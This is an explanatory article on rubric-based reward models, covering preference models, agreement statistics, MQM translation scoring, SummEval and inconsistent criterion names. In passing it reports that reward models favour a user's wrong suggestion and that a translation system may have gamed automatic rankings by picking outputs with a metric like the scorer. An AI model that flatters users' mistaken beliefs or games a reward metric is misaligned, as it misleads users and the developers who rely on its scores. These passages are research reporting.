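# Rubric-based reward models and the problem of defining their criteria

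## What a rubric reward is and what it replaces

A rubric-based reward is a score for a language model's answer. A person or another model writes a list of criteria for a good answer, a judge (usually also a language model) decides which of them the answer meets, and a rule combines the verdicts into one number. Developers use this number to compare models and, increasingly since 2025, to train them. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. Before rubrics, the reward came mostly from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer.

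### Rewards learned from preferences

To build a preference reward model, a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. After collecting many such pairs, the developer trains a model to score answers so that the chosen one tends to come out above the rejected one. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise:

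P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the leader, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the difference matters. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3, so pairs scored in the wrong order affect training most. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into the score.

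The annotator never has to explain what makes an answer good, which makes the data easy to collect but leaves out the reason for each choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "scalar collapse" among the model's limitations, meaning that safety, helpfulness and everything else end up in one number and the reward model has to trade them off somehow. People also sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that single scores cannot represent. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ in taste, and pairwise choices alone cannot be used to tell how many kinds of taste are mixed together in the data.

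*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that without the reasons for people's preferences, a Bradley-Terry model relies on statistical patterns across similar examples, which are often superficial. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that annotators tend to choose the longer answer and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of what people prefer.

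The problem has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the standard leaderboard. When the correct answer opened with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think..."), the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could otherwise rank correctly, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model also favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to prevent this, penalised correct answers for being long. Most of these tests used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about advice or essays, where length is hard to separate from substance.

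### Rewards from answers that a program can check

Some prompts don't require a model of preferences because a program can check the response. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training, which keeps the same training objective but replaces the reward model with a deterministic checking function. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or a sensible length, none of which can be judged from the correctness of the final result.

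Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no such check. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which deals with video scripts, identifies three obstacles: no program can verify overall quality, the answer has to satisfy several requirements at once, and many different answers would be fine. Paying people to judge every answer is slow and expensive. The textbook puts one human preference label at about a dollar or more, and a label from a strong language model at less than a cent. Rubrics are an attempt to approximate a checkable answer for these prompts by breaking "is this good?" into questions that a cheap judge can answer.

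### Kinds of rubric

The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers have long marked essays against written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the rubric for a prompt as a set of criteria. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on those criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add that the criteria are written in natural language, organised, divided into mutually independent units, and open to separate and repeatable checking. These four properties are better read as a description of a good rubric than of a typical one.

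A rubric reprinted in the textbook shows why. The prompt asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. Half of the ten criteria are "hard rules", such as naming exactly five artifacts. The other half are "principles", such as clear and well-organised communication, precision without needless detail, and a consistent, readable format. The hard rules are *prompt-specific*, and most would make no sense for another request. The principles are close to *general* criteria, which a developer could attach to almost any prompt. But the principles overlap, so a muddled answer could lose marks on clarity, precision and readability for the same fault.

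Rubrics also differ in how the judge applies them. In *holistic* scoring, the judge weighs all the criteria together and returns one judgment. In *analytic* scoring, it returns a separate judgment for each criterion. Each judgment can be *graded*, say from 1 to 5, or *binary*, meaning yes or no. Chen and colleagues call a rubric of yes-or-no items "atomic" and treat holistic rubrics as a forerunner of the method, since a single overall score doesn't separate the criteria. Shan and Shao observe that binary verdicts are easy to combine but coarse. Descriptions of several levels can distinguish a passable answer from an excellent one if the judge can tell the levels apart.

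These choices can be combined in any way. In InfoBench, an instruction-following dataset, experts gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 under a general rubric and also answered yes-or-no questions specific to the instruction. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a shift in training from broad principles towards prompt-specific rubrics, with the newest methods rewriting the rubric as the policy changes.

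The broad principles are often called a *constitution*, after Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022. A constitution applies to all prompts, unlike a prompt-specific rubric. In the best-known part of the method, a language model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle from the constitution, and picks the better answer. Those choices then train an ordinary preference reward model, which gives each answer a single score. In this original form, the principles affect the reward only through the training choices, whereas a rubric's criteria are used each time an answer is scored.

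Shan and Shao express the difference in scope in Bayesian terms. The constitution is a prior over criteria, held before seeing the prompt, and the rubric is that prior updated on the prompt. For example, "be accurate" becomes "get the dose right" when the question is about medicine. They offer this as a common notation and do not claim that training systems carry out exact Bayesian updates.

### A parent asks about a fever

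Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric for the prompt has three criteria. Criterion A is worth 10 points and requires the answer to give a dose based on the child's weight. Criterion B is worth 5 points and requires the answer to list warning signs that mean the child should see a doctor. Criterion C subtracts 6 points if the answer recommends aspirin, which doctors avoid for feverish children because it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver.

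Suppose the question gets two answers. The first is short and rather dry. It names paracetamol, gives the dose per kilogram and lists the signs that mean the family should see a doctor. The second contains the same information in a warmer tone, adds advice on drinks and light clothing, and ends by saying that aspirin will do if there is no paracetamol in the house.

| Criterion | Weight | Dry answer | Warm answer |
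|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives a dose by weight | +10 | met | met |
| B: names warning signs that need a doctor | +5 | met | met |
| C: recommends aspirin | −6 | not met | met |
| Sum | | 15 | 9 |

A preference reward model might well give the two answers similar scores, because the warm answer gains roughly as much from its length and tone as it loses from one dangerous line. The score doesn't show this trade-off. Even a correct pairwise choice would not help much, because pairwise preference collapses all the criteria into a single comparison, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put it in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Under the rubric, the answers' scores differ by six points, and the verdict on criterion C shows where the fault is.

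The sum alone would not always do so. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward. With a penalty of −5 for aspirin, an answer that gave a dose and recommended aspirin would earn 5 points, the same as one that only named the warning signs.

### Agreement, and why it is not validity

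All this assumes that the verdicts are right. Researchers use a language model as judge in the hope that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, a difference that Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) call the generation-verification gap in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They add that rubric-based judges are often imprecise. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers, but the obvious measure, the percentage that match, can be badly misleading.

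Say a doctor and a judge each read 100 answers to the fever question and mark those that recommend aspirin. The doctor marks 10, the judge marks 10, and only 4 of these are the same answers. They also agree on the 84 answers that neither marked, so their verdicts match on 88%, which sounds respectable. But two raters who each marked 10 answers at random would match on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), simply because aspirin is rare. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

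kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that never marked aspirin would match the doctor on 90% of the answers but have a kappa of 0.

*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha is about 0.34 in the example. Researchers tend to choose it when there are more than two raters, when some ratings are missing, or when the scale is graded and a 4 versus a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

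Sometimes only the order of the answers matters. *Kendall's tau* is the share of answer pairs that two raters order alike minus the share they order differently. Four answers make six pairs, so if the judge swaps only the doctor's second and third places, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A judge that marks every answer one point lower than the doctor matches none of the doctor's scores but still has a tau of 1. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, preferred a version of tau that allows for ties over kappa because language models often compress or shift the scale compared with human raters.

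None of these figures shows that a score has *validity*, meaning that it measures the quality it is named after. Raters can agree perfectly on a score that lacks it. Huynh and colleagues used two sets of ratings of the same school essays, both meant to capture essay quality. One rubric mentions awareness of the audience and explicitly tells raters to ignore writing conventions, while the other scores conventions and doesn't mention audience. Even if the raters within each group agreed perfectly, the two sets of ratings would measure somewhat different things.

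Xie and colleagues are careful on this point. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with a human audit of 600 decisions and found 90.9% agreement, weighted by the importance of the criteria, with the disputes concentrated in softer matters such as completeness and clarity. Even so they call GPT-4o's labels an operational reference and decline to treat them as ground truth. (The 90.9% is also a raw figure, with no correction for chance.)

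The rubric itself can also be at fault. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) starts from the observation that an answer can satisfy every criterion and still fail at the task. The fever rubric has this flaw. An answer could state a dose by weight that is ten times too high, list the warning signs and leave out aspirin. Criterion A requires a dose by weight but not the correct one, so every judge who applied it literally would award 15 points.

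### From criterion to reward

Rewarding an answer with a rubric involves several stages. First, someone *defines* each criterion, which includes deciding whether "gives a dose by weight" means any dose or a correct one. An expert or a language model then *finds the criteria for the prompt*, in this case three for a question about fever, and sets their weights. The policy writes its answer, and the judge *scores the answer on each criterion*. In the setup Xie and colleagues study, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns either a yes-or-no verdict or a probability that the answer meets the criterion. An *aggregation* rule combines the verdicts, in the example by adding up the weights. Finally, a developer *uses the result* to rank models or update the policy.

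The policy still receives one number, 15 or 9, as it would from a preference reward model. With a rubric, though, the developer can trace an odd reward to the verdict on criterion C, and then to the wording the judge was given. Nothing in the process does this automatically. If criterion A lets a tenfold overdose through, the judge applies it as written, the aggregation rule adds its 10 points, and training makes such answers more likely.

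## Scoring by aspect in machine translation and summarisation

A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, and a news article has many acceptable summaries. No program can list them all, so researchers in both fields have long asked people to score their systems' output, and have had to tell them what to look for. They began with a few aspects, such as fluency, that apply to every text. This work exposed many of the difficulties that now arise when a judge applies a rubric.

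### From adequacy and fluency to marked errors

*Adequacy* is how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves, and *fluency* is how well it reads in the target language. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces the pair to a 1966 report, which called them fidelity and intelligibility. The workshop that later became WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, ran its first evaluation campaign in 2006 and had participants rate both aspects on five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016, raters ranked competing translations instead. WMT then adopted a single continuous score focused on adequacy, partly because fluency and adequacy had correlated highly in its 2016 results.

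A single score can rank two systems, but it doesn't show what is wrong with either. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a framework that came out of two European research projects between 2012 and 2018, an annotator highlights each error in a translation and assigns it a type and a severity. A formula then turns these marks into a score. Users can prune or extend MQM's hierarchy of error types. The version that Freitag and colleagues used has five main categories: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale conventions (such as date formats). Accuracy, for example, covers additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text.

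An error is *major* if it could confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent part of the text. It is *minor* if a reader would notice it but not be misled. *Neutral* marks record an annotator's preferences and carry no penalty.

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (text too garbled to separate the errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
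| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

For example, a German leaflet might tell parents to give their child 5 ml of fever syrup at most four times a day ("Geben Sie dem Kind höchstens viermal täglich 5 ml Fiebersaft"). A system translates this as "Give the child at least four times a day 5 ml fever juice ." An annotator might mark "at least" as a major mistranslation (5), "fever juice" as a minor terminology error (1), the word order as a minor style error (1) and the space before the full stop as a minor punctuation error (0.1), for a total penalty of 7.1. If a second annotator agrees but a third gives 6.1 because they consider the word order a matter of taste, the sentence's score is the average, about 6.8, where 0 is perfect.

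Freitag and colleagues chose the weights on statistical grounds. They fixed the minor penalty at 1 and tried major penalties from 1 up to 10, which is the major penalty the MQM standard recommends. They settled on 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart, but nobody measured whether a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one.

The annotators' short guide gives rules for some awkward cases. If a single stretch of text contains several errors, the annotator marks only the most severe, or, if they are equally severe, the one whose category comes first in the typology. A translation that looks doubtful on its own but is acceptable in the context of the document doesn't count as an error. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment (one or more sentences), so the worst possible score is 25. Freitag and colleagues deliberately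 left other questions open, such as whether a translator should convert inches to centimetres, because they had hired professionals and preferred to rely on their judgment.

### What changed when experts did the scoring

The study re-scored systems from WMT's 2020 campaign on 1,418 English-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-English segments. It compared ten sets of translations for each language pair, including some by people. Three professional translators from a pool of six marked each segment.

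For Chinese-English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked it second, behind only another human translation. Its average penalty was 3.62, compared with 5.03 for the best machine. The two rankings of systems were negatively correlated. For English-German, where WMT had used researchers and translators, the correlation was positive but low. A human translation that deliberately paraphrased existing ones rose from tenth place to third in the professionals' ranking. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less skilled raters favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

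These results could mean that marking errors works better than giving a score, or only that professionals judge better than crowd workers. Another comparison by Freitag and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. Crowd workers and a different group of professionals both used a plain scale from 0 to 6, with short descriptions of the levels and no error marking. The professionals again put every human translation first, and their ranking of systems mostly agreed with MQM. The crowd workers scored one Chinese-English machine system slightly above both human translations. Since both groups had the same written descriptions, much of the correction must have come from the raters' skill.

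Error marking still added information beyond the professionals' plain scores. On individual segments, those scores and the MQM scores had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5, and MQM spread the systems further apart. However, annotators applied MQM differently. Their average penalties stayed within about 20% of the mean for English-German and 30% for Chinese-English, but their use of the error categories varied much more. One Chinese-English annotator deducted an average of 1.13 points per segment for fluency and another deducted 0.33, although both had similar workloads.

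### Four aspects of a summary

Summarisation researchers kept to broad aspects. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings of 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. Each summary received a score from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- *Coherence*: the sentences build on one another and form an organised account of the topic.
- *Consistency*: every statement follows from the source article.
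- *Fluency*: each sentence is free of grammatical, capitalisation and formatting problems that make it hard to read.
- *Relevance*: the summary contains only the important information, without repetition or excess.

Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarisation scored every summary under the same instructions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, so the definitions alone did not produce close agreement, even among experts. In a second round, an expert rechecked any score that differed from another expert's by more than two points if the other two experts were within a point of each other. If scores differed by more than two points and no two experts were within a point of each other, all three rechecked their scores. Alpha among the experts rose to 0.71.

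The definitions stayed the same between the rounds, but the experts could now see one another's scores and discuss the contested cases. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the first-round average, and they asked the experts to stay critical. Some of the gain no doubt came from correcting slips and some from conformity, and a single alpha cannot separate the two. The experts still disagreed most on coherence and relevance.

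The crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did in the first round. Yet when Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between the two groups was close to 0. The crowd workers also gave much the same score on all four aspects, as though they were rating a single general impression. One summary about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace was factually correct but contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, lowering its consistency score because of a fault in fluency.

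*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports roughly zero agreement in earlier experiments with the same four aspects, apparently because annotators struggled to tell them apart. The researchers dropped fluency and relevance and asked only about coherence and consistency.

### Metrics that predict one aspect at a time

The standard automatic metrics for summaries gave a single number. ROUGE, the most common, counts how many words or word sequences a summary shares with human-written reference summaries. To find out what these metrics measure, Fabbri and colleagues ranked the models by their average score on each metric and compared each ranking with the experts' ranking on each aspect. The table gives Kendall's tau for two metrics and two simple properties of the text. ROUGE-3 counts shared three-word sequences, and chrF counts shared character sequences.

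| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The third row gives a reason to doubt that ROUGE-3 is a good measure of consistency. The length of the copied passages predicts consistency almost as well as ROUGE-3 does, although it involves no checking of facts. Most of the models copied heavily from the article, and copied sentences are usually true to it. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this explains the strong correlation. If so, the correlation would weaken for models that write in their own words.

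Later metrics scored each aspect separately. UniEval, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), turns each aspect into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a coherent summary of the document. A language model trained to answer these questions gives a probability for "yes" and for "no", and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. This is close to how a judge applies one criterion of a rubric.

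*G-Eval* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a general model such as GPT-4 without special training. The model is given the definition of an aspect, writes out evaluation steps, and then produces a score. Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, to get finer distinctions than whole numbers allow. If the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a score of 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.1 to 5, the result is 3.8. Both teams tested their metrics by correlating them with SummEval's expert scores, one aspect at a time. These tests are least dependable for coherence and relevance, because the expert scores are least dependable for those aspects.

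Language models appealed to researchers as raters partly because they cost less than people. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) puts the cost of scoring SummEval's 1,600 summaries at $3.20 and estimates that human evaluation would cost 10 to 20 times as much. But a language model's scores depend more on the definition in the prompt, and researchers have not always copied SummEval's definitions faithfully. The ChatGPT study defines coherence partly as sentences that together "sound natural", which is hard to distinguish from fluency. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024), the prompt defines fluency only as the quality of individual sentences and leaves out the grammar and formatting problems that SummEval's raters were told to look for. The models and the human raters were therefore given different instructions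 for aspects with the same names.

A high correlation also doesn't show that a metric responds to the right aspect. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested this more directly by damaging a text in one respect and checking whether the score fell. For example, they changed "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic", which is equally fluent but false. They wrote 34 templates for such changes, covering 18 criteria, and asked people how far each change should lower the score. The scores from the 25 metrics tested often didn't match these judgments. The same test would suit a rubric judge, whose verdict on the dose should change when the dose changes but not when only the tone does.

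### How far the aspects are separate

Separate scores are useful only if the aspects vary separately. Sai and colleagues measured how human scores for different criteria correlated in six tasks, including dialogue, image captions and text written from data. Most pairs of criteria had a Kendall's tau below 0.5, and many were below 0.3. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was, which people may hardly distinguish. For image captions, the correlation between thoroughness and correctness was 0.41.

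Two aspects can be dependent even when their correlation is low. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes a reanalysis of summaries from a 2004 evaluation in which language quality and coverage of the source had almost no correlation. Good language was still a precondition for high coverage, because readers could not credit a summary with content they could not make out, but it did not guarantee high coverage. A weighted sum of the two scores would ignore this dependence and let good marks on one aspect make up for failure on the other.

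Translation is an exception to the low correlations. Sai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fluency and adequacy scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.69, and conclude that this justifies WMT's use of a single score. That conclusion seems too generous, because a correlation of 0.69 means that one score accounts for only about 48% of the variation in the other. Some of the overlap may also come from raters failing to distinguish the aspects, as happened with SummEval's crowd workers.

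Among strong systems, the most fluent may not be the most accurate. In the English-German results of Freitag and colleagues, the machine system with the fewest fluency penalties ranked fourth of the seven machines on accuracy, and the most accurate machine ranked second on fluency. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, cite theoretical work showing that adequacy and fluency trade off, and ask which of the two decides a ranking based on total penalties. The answer depends on how much the systems being compared differ on each.

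Say three systems have adequacy penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and fluency penalties of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The totals are 1.6, 3.5 and 5.4, so the ranking follows adequacy exactly, even though the fluency ranking is the reverse. Shayegh and Kazemi express the balance as

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

which is above 0.99 in this example. A value near 1 means that adequacy dominates, and a value near 0 means that fluency does. The balance also affects which automatic metrics look good, because researchers judge a metric by how well it reproduces the human ranking. In a year when the entrants differ mainly in adequacy, metrics that are sensitive to adequacy come out ahead.

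Earlier work treated this as a bias to remove. Shayegh and Kazemi object that no one knows the true distribution of translation systems, so no one can tell how far a sample departs from it. They let the evaluator choose β, then weight the systems unequally to produce it, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. No weighting can take β outside the range found among individual pairs of systems.

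The same arithmetic applies to rubrics. In the fever example, the two answers differed only on the aspirin criterion, so that criterion determined the ranking even though it carried less weight than the dose criterion.

### WMT in 2025 and training on quality scores

WMT has since moved partway back towards holistic scoring. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems and used full MQM for only two language pairs, English-Korean and Japanese-Chinese. For the others, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation. They marked errors and their severity but not their type, then set an overall score from 0 to 100 on a slider. Marking errors makes annotators look for them before forming an overall judgment, but the score is no longer calculated from the marks.

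The campaign also showed that automatic scores can differ widely from human ones. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human raters. Before the human results were in, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic rankings might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality metric to pick one. The metric that picks the translation is much like the one that later scores it. The rankings alone don't establish that this explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's results.

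Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that language models used as judges were best at ranking whole systems. On individual segments, older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better, including chrF, which only counts matching characters. The organisers call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. The automatic evaluators did poorly at locating errors and grading their severity, even though they received half credit for finding an error but misjudging its severity. Some also gave high scores to fluent text that had nothing to do with the source.

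This matters for rubrics because training depends on comparisons between individual answers. A judge whose errors average out over thousands of segments can rank systems correctly and still give many individual answers the wrong reward. The findings from 2026 may add evidence. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on the human evaluation of translation, lists them as forthcoming under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which suggests that annotators compare translations side by side.

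Researchers have already used error marks to train translation models. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024), Ramos and colleagues used an automatic evaluator to predict where errors occur and how severe they are, then used these predictions to reward individual words or parts of words. They report better translations than with one reward for the whole sentence. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2025), Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues instead train translation models with the kind of preference-based methods that developers use to adapt general language models.

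Summarisation models combined several rewards even earlier. One model in SummEval, from 2018, alternated between rewards for overlap with a reference, for including key phrases and for following logically from the reference text. Another used a reward that combined ROUGE with a model of coherence. The experts gave this second model 3.71 for coherence, compared with 3.22 and 3.28 for two other models that also select sentences from the article, but the article's first three sentences alone scored 4.16.

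A third model had a reward for novel wording. It beat an older model, the Pointer Generator, on the version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words (0.373 against 0.360). But the experts scored it lower on all four aspects, including consistency, where it got 3.27 against the older model's 4.65. Two scores intended to measure quality can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders. The comparison doesn't show that the novelty reward caused the lower expert scores, because the models differ in other ways too.

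### Error typologies and rubrics compared

MQM and rubrics both break a judgment into named parts and put it back together with a formula. The parts correspond only roughly.

| | MQM | Prompt-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of judgment | an error type, such as mistranslation | a criterion, such as "names warning signs" |
| Importance | severity, which the annotator sets for each error | weight, which the author usually sets in advance |
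| Definition | a guide shared by all texts | the wording of the criterion |
| Repeated faults | each one counts, up to five errors in all | usually one verdict per criterion |
| Direction | subtracts for errors | mostly adds for required content |
| Scope | one typology for all texts | new criteria for each prompt |

An annotator sees an error before deciding how serious it is, whereas a rubric's author has to guess in advance. Criterion C in the fever example deducts 6 points whether the answer mentions aspirin as a last resort or recommends it every four hours. But the rubric's author knows what the prompt is about and can set the penalties to suit it, which a general typology cannot do. Many versions of MQM have a *critical* severity above major, which Freitag and colleagues dropped because its meaning depends on the application. In their scheme, a translation loses 5 points for "at least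 four times a day" in a medicine leaflet, the same as for a major mistranslation in a football report. A rubric for the leaflet could give the dose more points than all the other criteria combined.

The two methods also miss different things. MQM annotators look for any error, so they can penalise one that nobody foresaw, such as the tenfold overdose that criterion A misses. But subtracting for errors works in translation largely because annotators can check for omissions against the source text. A question about a child's fever has no source text, so if an evaluator only subtracted for errors, an empty answer would score a perfect 0. Someone has to write down what a good answer should contain, which is the purpose of the criteria that add points.

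Rubric writers could adopt MQM's treatment of overlap with little change. Under the MQM guide, annotators record only one error when several types fit the same words, and they follow a rule for choosing the type. The museum rubric has no such rule for its overlapping principles. A shared typology also makes scores easier to compare across texts, since a penalty of 5 always corresponds to one major error or a fixed number of smaller ones. A score of 15 on the fever rubric has no equivalent on the museum rubric, because the two have different criteria, weights and maximum totals.

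## Criterion names without shared definitions

Two papers can both report a gain in "fluency" while measuring different things. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz et al., 2020) reports how often this happens in research on natural language generation, the study of systems that write text.

### Two decades of human evaluations

"Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation" (Howcroft et al., 2020) examined all 578 papers published at the main natural language generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. In 165 of them, people had assessed a system's output, for a total of 478 separate evaluations. Researchers call the quality that an evaluation measures a "quality criterion", although most of these criteria are broad aspects such as fluency, not rubric items.

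For each evaluation, annotators copied the criterion's name, its definition and the question put to the raters, then paraphrased what the paper seemed to have measured. They grouped evaluations that measured much the same thing, whatever the papers called it, and gave each group a standard name. The papers had used 204 names, but the grouping produced only 71 distinct criteria.

The papers often lacked information the annotators needed. Of the 478 evaluations, 98 had no named criterion, 279 (58%) had no definition, and 311 (65%) did not include the question raters had answered. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria. Annotators took 25 to 30 minutes on average to read and annotate a paper, even in the final round.

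The figure of 71 is rough, because the annotators often disagreed about which standard criterion a paper had used. When nine of them independently annotated ten other papers, Krippendorff's alpha for this choice was only 0.12, and it was 0.25 for the five who agreed best with everyone else. Howcroft and colleagues blame the disagreement on the papers' unclear reporting and on names that covered several criteria at once. They revised their guidelines once more before annotating all 165 papers but did not test agreement again. The counts of missing definitions depend much less on such judgments.

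### One name for several qualities, and several names for one

| Name in the papers | Different readings | Some of the things it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | flow, grammaticality, readability, humanlikeness |
| Readability | 10 | ease of reading, fluency, usefulness for a task |
| Coherence | 8 | logical structure, good ordering, appropriate content |
| Naturalness | 6 | naturalness, clarity, humanlikeness |
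| Accuracy | 4 | correctness relative to the input, whether readers can tell what an expression refers to |

The published list for fluency repeats one entry, so it contains 14 distinct readings. Many are combinations, such as grammaticality plus readability.

Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, cite three papers from 2020 that use fluency as a criterion. One says only that raters judged the fluency of questions. Another defines fluency as being grammatical and well formed, and a third requires both correct grammar and correct logic. A grammatical sentence would do well under the second definition even if it were clumsy or made no sense, but a nonsensical sentence would be marked down under the third.

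Papers also use different names for the same criterion. In the 165 papers, "correctness", "accuracy", "informativeness" and even "clarity" could all mean that the output's content was correct relative to the input. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) cites one paper that defines "fluent" as grammatically correct and another that defines "readability" as grammaticality.

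Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that each asked raters about two to four criteria at once, along the lines of "how grammatical and readable is this text?" One rater may give more weight to grammar and another to readability, so their scores can differ even if they agree about both.

### Why such scores cannot be compared or reproduced

Suppose one laboratory finds that a new system is more fluent than an old one, and a second laboratory finds the opposite. If the first asked whether the sentences were grammatical and the second asked whether the text flowed, both could be right. A reader who sees only the word "fluency" can't tell whether the results conflict. A third laboratory can't repeat either study without knowing what question it asked. If it writes its own question and gets a different result, it won't know whether the original finding was unreliable or the new question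 measured something else.

Evaluations with different designs can still be comparable if they measure the same criterion. Belz and colleagues identify a criterion by what makes a system count as better, regardless of the number of raters, the scale or the rest of the design. They describe one study that timed eight people making flight reservations through a dialogue system, and another in which 200 people tried to complete search tasks. In both, a system counts as better if people finish sooner, so both measure task completion speed.

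When a criterion's name, definition and question disagree, Belz and colleagues go by the question, because that is what the raters answered. In one study, raters judged whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, but the criterion was called "naturalness". Belz and colleagues classify it as native-speaker likeness. "Is your bank account overdrawn" is good English but would be odd in the middle of a recipe, and raters can judge whether a sentence fits only if they know the context.

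### Classifying a criterion

Howcroft and colleagues organised their 71 criteria with a scheme that Belz, Mille and Howcroft had published the same year. It classifies each criterion in three ways:

- *Type of quality.* A *correctness* criterion counts errors, so an output with none is perfect. A *goodness* criterion also has a better and a worse end, but nobody can say in general what a perfect output would be. A *feature*, such as length or formality, may be desirable in one setting and undesirable in another.
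- *Form or content.* The criterion may concern how the text says something, what it says, or both together.
- *Frame of reference.* A rater may need only the text itself, the text and the input, or something external, such as established facts or a user's task.

The table applies the scheme to three common names.

| Name and meaning | Type | Form or content | Frame of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
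| Fluency: the text flows | goodness | both | the text itself |
| Fluency: no grammatical errors | correctness | form | the text itself |
| Accuracy: agrees with the source | correctness | content | the input |
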